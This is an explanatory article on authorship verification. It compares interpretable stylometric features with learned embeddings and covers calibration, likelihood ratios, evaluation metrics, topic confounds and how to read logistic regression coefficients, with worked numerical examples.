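# Authorship verification with readable linguistic features or learned embeddings: what each can explain

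## The verification task and what an explanation of a verdict must do

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether one person wrote two given texts. It is a branch of stylometry, the measurement of writing style, and relies on people keeping the same small habits of language, such as how often they write *of* or *but*, where they put commas, and how they open a clause. *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos* (Halvani and Titze, 2026) lists uses beyond criminal cases: linking several online accounts to one person, helping to detect research misconduct, and checking that the person at a keyboard is still the account's owner.

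Two kinds of system verify authorship. One measures named features of each text, such as the rate of commas, and weighs them. The other passes each text through a neural network that returns a vector of hundreds of numbers, called a learned embedding, and measures how close the two vectors lie. The two kinds differ a good deal in whether anyone can say why they reached a particular verdict, which is a separate question from how often they are right.

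### Verification and attribution

The better-known task is authorship attribution, which picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. Its classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays from the 1780s supporting the US constitution. Suddaby and Ross (2026) recount in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* how Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace (1963) counted 70 function words, grammatical words with little meaning of their own, to decide whether James Madison or Alexander Hamilton wrote twelve disputed papers. The evidence favoured Madison.

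If a third person had written one of the twelve papers, the comparison would still have pointed to Madison or Hamilton, whichever was closer in style, because they were the only candidates. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls this the closed-set form of attribution and contrasts it with an open-set form, in which a method must also detect when the true author is missing from the list.

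Verification involves one candidate instead of a list. A "no" verdict does not require identifying another author, as *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) points out for student work. An instructor who concludes that a program does not fit a student's earlier code still doesn't know who wrote it. Any attribution problem can be split into verification problems, one for each candidate. Turning a verification problem into an attribution problem is harder, because "somebody else" is not a candidate with a writing sample. To weigh the evidence for and against the candidate, a system therefore needs some information about how other people write.

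### Five steps from two texts to a verdict

*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) includes a convenient example, a pair of fan fiction passages by different writers. One describes the end of a lightsaber duel, and the other describes a clan surprised by rats.

Researchers first cut the texts to similar lengths, remove names and stock phrases, and sometimes replace content words with placeholders, so that a system cannot match two texts just because both are about rats. Both passages in this pair show apostrophes as double quotation marks (*can"t*, *didn"t*), which is a quirk of the data rather than a habit of either writer. Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *CAVE*, found the same quirk throughout their fan-fiction data, and the language model they had trained to verify authorship cited it as a sign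 that two texts had the same author.

The next step, representation, turns each text into numbers. Zeng and colleagues used Gram2Vec, which records the frequencies of more than 600 grammatical and lexical features, and then converted each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average in a reference corpus. The rat passage scores 2.2 on *when*, which it uses twice, while the duel passage never uses the word and scores −0.4. An adjective followed by a proper noun (*vengeful Sith*, *fallen Master*) scores 3.8 in the duel passage and −0.3 in the rat passage. An embedding model would also turn each passage into a list of numbers, but none of them would stand for *when* or for anything else a reader could look up.

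The third step compares the two lists, and the fourth reduces the comparison to a score. Zeng and colleagues do both at once with the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the fan-fiction pair, the cosine is 0.09. A system built on logistic regression does the steps separately. It first takes the difference on each feature, then computes a weighted sum of the differences.

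Last, the system needs a threshold to turn the score into an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.09 means "different authors", which is correct. Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5 for the example rather than deriving it from the texts. A lower threshold accepts more true matches but also more false ones.

The two kinds of system differ at the second step. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) built both kinds for the same set of blog posts by 2,287 authors. Five of their systems counted features such as pairs of adjacent characters or function words, and two used embeddings. They scored the counts with a probability model and the embeddings with cosine similarity, then applied the same final conversion to all seven. Zeng and colleagues used cosine similarity for both features and embeddings.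 So a system that uses embeddings can still have a third step that anyone could check with a calculator, but the numbers entering that calculation don't correspond to named features.

### When the answer is a statement of evidence

Ghatpande and colleagues set out the view that an expert in court should not declare that the defendant wrote the letter, because that decision belongs to the judge or jury. The expert should instead report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the texts share an author than if they do not. The numerator reflects how similar the texts are, and the denominator reflects how typical that similarity would be among other writers. If two letters share a habit that many writers have, the similarity is only weak evidence that the same person wrote both.

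The court multiplies its prior odds by this ratio. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant wrote the letter at 1 to 100, and comparing the texts gives a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds become 50 to 100, a probability of one in three, so the defendant probably did not write it, despite the high ratio.

A raw score must be calibrated before it can be used as a likelihood ratio. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that the cosine scores of LUAR, a neural model trained to recognise authors, can only rank pairs until they are calibrated. Calibration usually means fitting a logistic regression with one input, the score *x*, on pairs whose authorship is known. This gives a shift α and a scale β, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then α + β*x*. The known pairs should resemble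 the case in hand, but there is no settled standard for how closely, so the expert has to choose, and an opposing expert can challenge the choice. This applies equally to readable features and embeddings, so the expert must still defend the fifth step even when the second is entirely readable.

### How evaluators score a system

A common measure in authorship verification is the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn same-author pair scores higher than a randomly drawn different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which a system accepts a pair as same-author, so a system with a high AUC can still give many wrong verdicts. Halvani and Titze tested ten methods on transcripts of German videos, including LambdaG, which scores a text by how well its grammar fits a known author's. On do-it-yourself videos with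 the topic words masked, LambdaG reached an AUC of 0.857, but only two thirds of its verdicts were right. It ranked the pairs well, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so it accepted 18 of the 30 different-author pairs along with 28 of the 30 same-author pairs.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection rate equals the false match rate. An EER of 15% means that the system rejects 150 of 1,000 same-author pairs and accepts 150 of 1,000 different-author pairs. Test sets often contain equal numbers of both kinds of pair, but casework may not. If an investigator compares an anonymous letter with writing by 1,000 people, one of whom wrote it, a system at that threshold would flag about 150 people who did not write it.

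The standard measure for likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, which gives each ratio a larger penalty the more strongly it favours the wrong conclusion. A ratio of 1, which favours neither side, has a penalty of 1. If the two texts have different authors, a ratio of 2 has a penalty of about 1.6 and a ratio of 100 about 6.7. If they have the same author, a ratio of 100 has a penalty of almost 0. Cllr is the mean of two averages, the average penalty for same-author pairs and the average penalty for different-author pairs. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. Scores can exceed 1. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications and found values as high as 1.66 in face comparison. They had hoped to establish what counts as a good value but could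 not, because the results depended so heavily on the data.

### What counts as an explanation

A method's average performance is of little use to someone dealing with a single verdict. A court has to weigh one disputed letter, an investigator has to decide whether to pursue one account, and a student accused of handing in another person's essay has to answer that accusation. Decision makers in such cases "need to know why", as Ramnath and colleagues put it. Barlow and colleagues write that a forensic expert must justify each step of calibration in terms a jury can follow.

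IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built a programme around this demand. HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) began in late 2022 and was planned to run for 45 months. Its official page, IARPA's *HIATUS*, calls for verifiable results and a system that human operators can trust and audit. In its contract announcement, IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the agency also wanted the tools to explain their attributions to non-experts. HIATUS funding supported the work of both Zeng and colleagues and Ramnath and colleagues.

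"Explanation" covers several demands here, and a system can meet one while failing another. The most basic is that the features be interpretable, meaning that a person understands what each one measures, as with the rate of commas. The 212th coordinate of an embedding is not interpretable in this sense, and Zeng and colleagues argue that this is so even when the calculation is transparent.

They also require features to be traceable, meaning that anyone should be able to recompute a feature's value from marked places in the text. Their example of a failure is "formality". The feature is interpretable because everybody understands the word, but two careful readers can disagree about how formal an email is, and no passage in it settles the matter. A count of *when* is traceable because readers can mark each occurrence and check the total. Traceability also helps readers find discrepancies.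 In the analysis that Zeng and colleagues publish, the feature that most separates the two fan-fiction passages is the word *further*, with a z-score of 5.3 in the rat passage, but the passage as printed does not contain that word, perhaps because they shortened it. A reader can discover this in a minute by checking the text, which nobody could do with a rating for formality.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights words as the grounds for its decisions. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task. The highlights would therefore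 be useful, but wholly unfaithful, because the highlighted words played no part in any decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, and that for a judge a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

An explanation can also describe the calculation accurately without being plausible. For example, the calculation separates the fan-fiction passages partly because one of them has a punctuation mark followed by an article or similar word far more often. A juror might well find this unconvincing.

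Written rationales can misdescribe the texts. The model that Ramnath and colleagues trained gives a verdict along with a short comparison under eight headings, from punctuation to tone. Three annotators checked the rationales for 150 pairs. They agreed that the details matched the texts in 78% of the comparisons overall, but in only 42% (63 of 150) for punctuation, where the model cited parentheses and ellipses that were not there. It was a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. Even an accurate rationale could be unfaithful to how the model reached its verdict, and there is no settled way to test for this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

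Finally, a verdict is auditable if an outsider can recompute, test and contest the steps that led to it. Ramnath and colleagues note that commercial models accessed over the internet can give different results from run to run, and that their providers can withdraw them, after which the verdict can't be recomputed. Readable features don't guarantee auditability either, because outsiders can't reproduce the z-scores if a laboratory withholds its reference corpus. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, which seems right for readable systems too.

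### The whole model and the single verdict

An explanation can also be global, covering the model's behaviour across all its data, or local, covering a single prediction (*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, 2026). Forensic work can use both. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of computer break-ins, analysts can use the global ranking of features to check the model against what they already know about attacks, and the local breakdown to document one decision in a report.

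Halvani and Titze give examples of both global and local explanations in authorship verification. For the global explanation, they describe a system by Aggazzotti and Smith that runs logistic regression on the differences between two transcripts of telephone calls. Its coefficients, the weights that stay the same for every pair, show that filler words, listeners' murmurs and laughter marks matter most to the model overall. For the local explanation, they split the LambdaG score for a single pair of masked video transcripts into the amount each word added. The split is exact because the score is a sum over words. The words that contributed most to the verdict included *So, jetzt* ("Well, now"), which the speaker used in both recordings.

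A global account of which features a model weights heavily cannot replace a local account of why it reached a particular verdict. Suppose a model has a large coefficient for laughter, but neither caller laughs in a disputed pair of telephone transcripts. The difference on that feature is zero, so multiplying it by the coefficient gives zero and laughter contributes nothing to the verdict. Someone given only a list of the model's large coefficients could wrongly conclude that laughter affected the verdict.

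## Turning a text into named, countable features

An explanation built from readable features can be no better than the feature values that go into it. Gram2Vec, the program behind the scores for the duel and the rats, shows where such values come from. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow (2024), in *GRAM2VEC*, describe 680 features in nine groups:

| Group | Features | What the program counts |
|---|---|---|
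| Letters | 63 | Each letter, capital and small |
| Punctuation | 19 | The 19 commonest marks in the training data |
| Emojis | 10 | Common emojis |
| Part-of-speech tags | 18 | Word classes such as noun, verb or interjection |
| Tag pairs | 324 | Two tags in a row, giving 18 × 18 combinations |
| Morphology | 46 | Grammatical forms such as past tense, plural or superlative |
| Dependency labels | 45 | A word's grammatical role, such as subject |
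| Constructions | 10 | Four kinds of cleft, two of relative clause, three of question, and the passive |
| Function words | 145 | Words such as *when*, *with* or *having* |

The program can find letters, punctuation marks, emojis and function words by matching the text against lists. For the other 443 features, it uses spaCy, an open-source program that labels each word's part of speech and builds a parse, a tree showing how the words depend on each other grammatically.

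Gram2Vec divides each count by the total for its group, so the rates in a group add up to 1. A comma rate of 0.4 means that 40% of the text's punctuation marks are commas. Adding full stops lowers that rate even if the number of commas stays the same. When a group's total is small, a single occurrence can produce an extreme rate. A text with one passive clause and none of the other nine constructions has a passive rate of 1, the same as a text with thirty passives and none of the other nine.

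Constructions take the most work, because they are patterns in the parse. An *it*-cleft is a sentence such as *It was a moral debt that I had inherited from my grandmother*, which splits a simpler statement in two to stress one part of it. spaCy puts *was* at the root of the tree. *It* is below the root as the subject, and so is *debt*, with the label "attr", which marks a noun that completes the verb *be*. *Inherited*, the verb of a relative clause, is below *debt*. Gram2Vec writes this tree as one long line of nested brackets, giving each word with its dictionary form, tag and label, and then searches the line with a regular expression, a formula for matching strings of characters. The expression matches a form of *be* followed by the subject *it*, a noun labelled "attr" and a verb heading a relative or adverbial clause, all of which this sentence has.

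Anyone can check this rule, but it doesn't exactly match what grammarians call a cleft. The pattern would count *It was a book that I had borrowed* even as an answer to "What did you drop?", where *it* means the thing dropped and the sentence isn't a cleft, because the tree has the same shape. *It was in Paris that we met* is a real cleft, but the pattern would miss it because it has no attr noun. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow accept that a pattern may miss some instances of a construction or match sentences that don't contain it. They wrote their patterns to fit the trees that spaCy produces, even where syntacticians might dispute those trees.

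### What a z-score depends on

A rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal, so Gram2Vec turns each rate *x* into a z-score, *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that rate in the reference corpus.

Suppose *when* makes up 4 of a text's 80 function words, a rate of 0.05. Compared with a reference corpus of news reports, where the average rate is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the z-score is 3, which looks like a striking habit. Compared with short stories, where the average is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the z-score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. A reader can find the same four occurrences in the text either way, but whether they look distinctive of the writer depends on the corpus.

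The choice of corpus can even change whether a feature makes two texts look more or less alike. If a second text has a rate of 0.03 for *when*, its z-score is 1 against the news reports and −0.5 against the stories. Cosine similarity multiplies the two texts' scores on each feature and adds up the products. The product for *when* is 3 × 1 = 3 against the news reports, which makes the texts look more alike, but 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 against the stories, which makes them look less alike.

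Methods that use differences avoid part of this problem. Burrows's Delta, from 2002, is the mean absolute difference between two texts' z-scores. According to *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026), it and its variants have become the standard baseline in computational stylometry. Subtracting the z-scores cancels the average, leaving (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/σ. The standard deviation remains, so the two texts are 2 standard deviations apart on *when* if the news reports are the reference, but only 1 apart if the stories are.

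The worked example in *GRAM2VEC* leaves its reference corpus unclear. It compares text messages by two people from PAN22, a public collection that also contains essays and emails. The description of the method suggests comparing text messages with other text messages to control for genre, but the discussion of interjections, on which the two writers score 2.20 and 0.66, describes a baseline that mixes several genres. A reader can't tell which is right by recounting the interjections. If the baseline was other text messages, 0.66 would mean that this person uses interjections somewhat more than most texters do, but if it was mixed, the score may only reflect that people write *oh* more often in messages than in essays.

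### From commas to machine judgements

The comma rate is about as readable as a feature can be, because anyone can recount the commas by hand. It is less certain that the writer put them there. In *CHiPS*, Avram and Ţurcaş (2026) identify Romanian authors from their use of single characters, but warn that punctuation may also reflect genre, period or editing.

Readers can also trace a count of passive clauses back to the text, but they need the program's definition of a passive to do so. Gram2Vec has a single feature for passives, while some other programs count those that name the agent with *by* separately from those that don't. Readers must also know some grammar, and they will sometimes disagree with the parser.

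Tag pairs are harder to interpret. The highest score for one of the text-message writers, 6.72, is for a coordinating conjunction followed by a subordinating one. This combination is easy to find in the messages, as *but why* in one and *But with* in another. *XAM* (2025) describes a tool that automates this search, using the Gram2Vec library to highlight every stretch of text that contains a chosen feature. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow read the two pairs as a sign that the writer expresses more complex relations between statements, but recounting the pairs cannot confirm that interpretation.

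Character n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive characters, can be traced exactly to the text but are often hard to interpret. The Romanian word *stil* ("style") contains the 2-grams *st*, *ti* and *il*, and a text search will find every instance of each. But as Avram and Ţurcaş point out, an n-gram can be a word ending, part of a function word or a piece of a repeated topic word. Its count combines all these uses, just as a count of *the* in English includes its appearances in *other* and *theatre*. The mixture is useful for identifying authors. In their test on 58 texts by ten authors, a model using single-character frequencies attributed 53 correctly, and one using sequences of two to five characters attributed all 58 correctly.

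The emotion and readability scores in ELFEN, a Python package that Zeng and colleagues also tried in their verification system, have familiar names but less direct links to the text. *elfen* (Maurer, 2026) lists 1,061 features, including 36 for emotion and 11 for readability. Readability scores are calculated with formulas. Flesch reading ease, for example, is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). A reader who counts syllables by the same rules can recompute the score, but cannot point to any one place that makes a text easy. For emotion, the package looks up words in lists of human ratings, then counts the words with high ratings or averages the ratings. Tracing such a score requires the same version of the list, and Maurer keeps updating the resources. The package also looks up each word separately, so *happy* gets the same rating in *not happy*. Most of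 the raters were Western and well educated, and Maurer advises treating the features as potentially noisy proxies.

Neurobiber predicts which features a text contains instead of counting them directly. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurobiber*, first built BiberPlus, which applies handwritten rules to spaCy's parses to count 96 features, many of them from the linguist Douglas Biber's work on speech and writing. They then trained a neural network to predict whether BiberPlus would find each feature in a stretch of 100 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The network is up to 56 times as fast as an existing open-source tagger. Its average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system, is 0.97. It also scores 0.97 on the feature "because", which covers any occurrence of that word, although a plain text search would make no mistakes.

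The network outputs yes or no for each feature without giving a location, so its features are interpretable but not traceable. A reader can still check the text for *because*, but if the word isn't there, nothing in the output explains why the network reported it. The F1 scores measure how well the network agrees with BiberPlus, not how often it is right about the text. If a parsing error caused BiberPlus to mislabel a feature and the network learned the same mistake, the test counts it as a success. Alkiek and colleagues recommend BiberPlus for tasks that need exact counts.

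LISA, an earlier system, takes its features from a language model's descriptions of style. Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, had GPT-3 describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts and rewrite its descriptions as short statements about the author. They trained a smaller model to score how well a statement fits a text, from 0 to 1, and chose 768 statements as features. The plain English statements make LISA's features easy to read, but a score can contradict the text. One post, written in capitals without any exclamation marks, scores 1.00 on "The author uses two exclamation marks," apparently because the model had learned to associate the statement with excitement.

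Patel and colleagues checked 2,000 of LISA's highest-scoring attributes by hand. They found fundamental errors, such as attributes that were absent or the opposite of the truth, in 10%, and spurious associations like the exclamation marks in 6%. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still be making judgements. LISA can score each sentence separately to show which ones raised the total, and the tool in *XAM* asks GPT-4o to find the passages behind features that a language model has proposed. In both cases a model selects the evidence for a model's judgement, and a reader who disagrees has no rule to apply.

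### When the parser is wrong

Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow do not report how often spaCy mislabels the texts they use, and one of the two conjunction pairs that produce the score of 6.72 looks doubtful. It comes from the message *Yeah but why is that her name*, a direct question in which most grammars would class *why* as an adverb. The other writer has no such pair and scores −0.28, so each pair adds about 3.5 to the first writer's score. Without the doubtful pair, 6.72 would fall to about 3.2.

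One wrong tag also affects several features. It changes the counts for that tag and for the tag pairs on either side, and it may change the morphology and the parse tree. Errors are also more common for some writers than for others. Maurer expects standard tools to split conventional text into words almost perfectly but to do worse on dialect and unusual spelling. The *GRAM2VEC* example includes such text, where one of the two people writes *her phone bruk up*.

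Such errors can make an explanation wrong without making verification less accurate. If spaCy mislabels a writer's favourite spelling in the same way every time, the wrong label recurs in all that writer's texts and still helps to link them, but the explanation names a construction that the writer did not use.

### Few words, large scores

In a text with 80 function words, one more *when* raises the rate by 1/80, or 0.0125. The news reports above have an average rate of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the only possible z-scores for zero to four occurrences are −2, −0.75, 0.5, 1.75 and 3. If each function word is an independent draw, a writer whose long-run rate is average would produce four or more by chance in about one such text in thirteen. A z-score of 3 would be very rare under a normal distribution, but in a text this short it is weak evidence of a habit.

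The reference corpus is part of the problem. Chance alone would give texts of this length a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a standard deviation of 0.01 must come from longer texts. Reference texts of the same length would bring the z-score below 2. A good reference corpus therefore matches the disputed texts in length as well as genre.

Rare features are worse because most texts don't contain them, so the standard deviation is tiny and a single use can produce a huge score. The second text-message writer scores 6.10 on *yours*, apparently from one message, *That was yours for something*. Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow warn that single choices influence the values in samples this small. BiberPlus can partly correct for this by recording only whether a feature occurs in each block of text. If a feature occurs ten times in a 500-token text, but only in two of its five blocks, the value is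 0.4. This reduces the effect of a burst of repetition, but it ignores how often the writer used the feature.

### Features that follow the topic

Stylometrists have long favoured function words because every writer needs them whatever the subject, and *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* still describes their signal as largely independent of topic. Mikros and Argiri (2007) tested this in *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*. They took 200 Greek newspaper articles by two authors, with 50 on culture and 50 on politics from each, and measured 68 features that were in theory topic-neutral, including letter frequencies, word lengths and the ten most common function words. A statistical classifier using these features identified the author of 96% of the articles. When trained to identify the topic instead, it was right for 79.5%, although the features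 included no content words.

They then tested each feature separately. Four of the ten function words, the words for *to*, *will*, *not* and *that*, varied in frequency with topic. So did 12 of the 32 letters, perhaps because the technical terms of a subject tend to begin with particular letters. Some of these letters varied for only one author, or in opposite directions for the two. Average sentence length was the same for both topics, but one author wrote longer sentences than the other about culture and shorter ones about politics. A verifier that had learned this difference from the cultural articles would have misattributed the political ones.

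Using only the 22 features that varied with author and not with topic, Mikros and Argiri still identified the author 93% of the time, while accuracy on topic fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. This is encouraging, but they chose the features using the same articles they tested on, which makes both results look better than they should. The study also covered only two authors and two topics, so it can't show which features would be unaffected by topic in other sets of texts.

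Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, tested whether features follow topic instead of style. They divided twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups of six, trained a classifier on one topic for the first group and another topic for the second, and swapped the topics for the test. A classifier that had learned topic instead of style would tend to name a writer from the wrong group. They repeated this with 100 different arrangements of writers and topics. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

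| Features | Correct | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Share of errors in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| 371 stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% |
| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |

Six of the eleven wrong authors are always in the other group, so a classifier that ignored topic would pick an author from that group in about 55% of its errors. Tag sequences and the stylometric features come close to that figure, while character and word n-grams are well above it. Grammar thus seems to be less affected by topic than wording is, at least in newspaper columns. Topic can still affect it, since pairs such as *vengeful Sith* helped to mark out the lightsaber duel, and a story without Sith has fewer occasions for them.

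Matching the topics of the test pairs doesn't necessarily stop a model from relying on content words. *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* (2025) reports that under stricter topic control, content words such as *family* and *computer* joined *um* and *ah* among the most important features. The strict tests paired different speakers on the same topic, which makes their content words more alike. A small difference in content words may therefore have become a sign of different speakers, the reverse of what one would expect.

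The usual precaution is to mask the topic before counting anything. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes two ways to do this. TextDistortion replaces infrequent words with symbols, and POSNoise replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their tags while keeping function words and punctuation. In the swapped-topic test, Altakrori and colleagues found that masking infrequent words cut wrong-group errors from 23.2% to 13.8% for character n-grams and from 29.6% to 15.3% for word n-grams. But masking leaves the most common function words in place, so it would not have removed the topic signal that Mikros and Argiri found in the Greek words for *not* and *will*.

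## How logistic regression reaches a verdict and how its coefficients explain it

Logistic regression takes the difference between two texts' z-scores on each feature, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results. It then converts the total into a probability that the texts have the same author. Anyone with the weights and z-scores can redo the sum for a single pair and see how much each feature added to it.

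### From two lists to a probability

If *x*ⱼ and *y*ⱼ are the two texts' z-scores on feature *j*, the model works with the absolute difference, *d*ⱼ = |*x*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ|. In *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, Aggazzotti and Smith tried several ways of combining the features of two telephone transcripts. With no control of topic, absolute differences gave an AUC of 0.858, while placing the two lists of features end to end gave 0.537, little better than guessing. A weighted sum of the two lists can't detect a match, because extra commas in the first text change the sum by the same amount however many the second text has. Signed differences also did worse than absolute ones. They change sign when the two texts swap places, although the right answer stays the same.

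The model then computes

*L* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *b*₀ is a constant called the intercept and the other *b*s are the coefficients. *L* is the log-odds of same authorship. A weighted sum can come out at any value, and so can log-odds, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The logistic function converts one into the other: *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to 0.88, and log-odds of 4 to 0.98.

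Most coefficients should be negative, since a difference between two texts normally counts against a common author, but some come out positive, which is harder to interpret. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of same authorship change when the difference on that feature grows by one unit and the other differences stay the same. Van der Bliek's (2024) Leiden University master's thesis, *Assessing the interpretability of word-based authorship verification methods for forensic applications*, reports a coefficient of −1.238 for average word length in tweets. The odds ratio is 0.29, so each extra unit of difference cuts the odds of same authorship by 71%.

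How far the probability falls depends on where it starts. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to 2.6 to 1, which lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.72. Even odds fall to 0.29 to 1, which lowers it from 0.50 to 0.22. Odds ratios are also easy to misread. The thesis describes an odds ratio of 1.257 as "an increase of 1.257 in odds", when the increase is 25.7%.

### How training sets the weights

The weights are learned from pairs of texts with known authors. Training uses maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the known answers most probable. In practice, this is done by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a same-author pair, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

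Stochastic gradient descent, a common way to fit the weights, adjusts them slightly after each pair. If the model gives a same-author pair a 0.6 probability of having the same author, the error is 0.4, and each weight rises by a small fraction of 0.4 times the pair's difference on that feature. The weights therefore change most for the features on which the two texts differ most.

A model with many features can also fit coincidences in its training data. If only three training pairs differ much on *whilst*, and all three happen to have different authors, training could give *whilst* a very large negative weight. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Its pull toward zero weakens as a weight shrinks, so most weights end up small but not zero. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights.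 Its pull stays constant, so many weights reach exactly zero, which leaves fewer features to interpret.

The size of a coefficient depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chose. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses logistic regression with 14 named features and an L2 penalty at *C* = 1.0. A lower *C* means a stronger penalty, which would shrink the weights overall and bring the odds ratios closer to 1, even on the same texts.

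### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone uses a model with an intercept of 2.0 and four features to compare an anonymous letter with one by a known writer.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −0.9 | 0.41 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Pronouns | −0.6 | 0.55 | 1.0 | −0.60 |
| Passives | −0.4 | 0.67 | 2.0 | −0.80 |
| Sentence length | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

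The contributions add up to −1.91. Adding the intercept gives log-odds of 0.09 and a probability of 0.52, which is close to an even chance. Commas have the largest coefficient, but passives lowered this score the most because the letters differ so much in how often they use them. If the letters did not differ on any feature, the log-odds would be 2.0 and the probability 0.88.

Suppose an expert for the other side rechecks the passives and finds that the parser mislabelled several sentences. The corrected difference is 0.5, which makes the contribution −0.20, the log-odds 0.69 and the probability 0.67. The expert can identify the mislabelled sentences and show how correcting them changes the sum, without changing the contributions of the other features.

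Contributions depend on the baseline, however. Many systems standardise the differences a second time, by subtracting the average difference among the training pairs and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the average difference is 1.1 on all four features. The two letters differ by only 0.5 on commas, which is less than average, so commas now contribute −0.9 × (0.5 − 1.1) = +0.54. (The standard deviation cancels out, because the coefficient grows or shrinks to match.) Passives contribute −0.36, pronouns +0.06 and sentence length +0.27. The intercept becomes −0.42, and the log-odds are still 0.09.

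Commas now count as evidence for a common author instead of against one, though the verdict is the same. Both accounts are correct because they use different baselines. The table compares the letters with two identical texts, while the second account compares them with an average training pair. The second baseline is probably closer to what a juror would expect, since any two letters differ a little. Readers can't interpret a list of contributions unless it states its baseline.

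### What the prior does to the answer

The 0.67 also depends on the share of training pairs that had the same author. If the penalty does not apply to the intercept, the trained model's average probability over the training pairs equals that share. Training on half same-author and half different-author pairs therefore gives the model a prior of one half for same authorship.

That may be far from the truth in a real case. Suppose 100 people could have written the anonymous letter, and nothing else points to any of them. The prior odds for each are 1 to 99, so the log-odds fall by ln 99, or about 4.6, from 0.69 to −3.9. The probability falls from 0.67 to 0.02. Only the intercept changes, while the texts, the coefficients and the contributions stay the same.

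If the training pairs were not evenly split, one must first subtract the logarithm of the ratio of same-author to different-author pairs. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set with 28,000 same-author pairs and 25,000 different-author pairs, which makes the adjustment only 0.11. For its test set, with 10,000 and 6,900, the adjustment would be 0.37. The adjustment also assumes that the pairs in the case resemble the training pairs in everything but proportion. If the 100 candidates are colleagues who write the same kind of report, their writing will differ less than that of strangers, and changing the intercept won't fix that.

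With equal priors, the model's odds can serve as a likelihood ratio, so Barlow and colleagues require equal priors when they use logistic regression for calibration. They still call the method relatively opaque, because it finds the boundary between same-author and different-author pairs without describing how the scores in each group are distributed. For example, log-odds of 0.69 mean a likelihood ratio of 2, but the model does not give the probability of the score in either group.

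### What a difference leaves out

Suppose two texts both score 3 on passives, a rate that few writers reach, and another two both score 0, the average. The difference is zero for both pairs, so the model treats the two matches as equally strong evidence, even though texts by different authors would match at 0 far more often than at 3. Absolute differences measure similarity but not typicality, or how common the shared score is, and a likelihood ratio depends on both.

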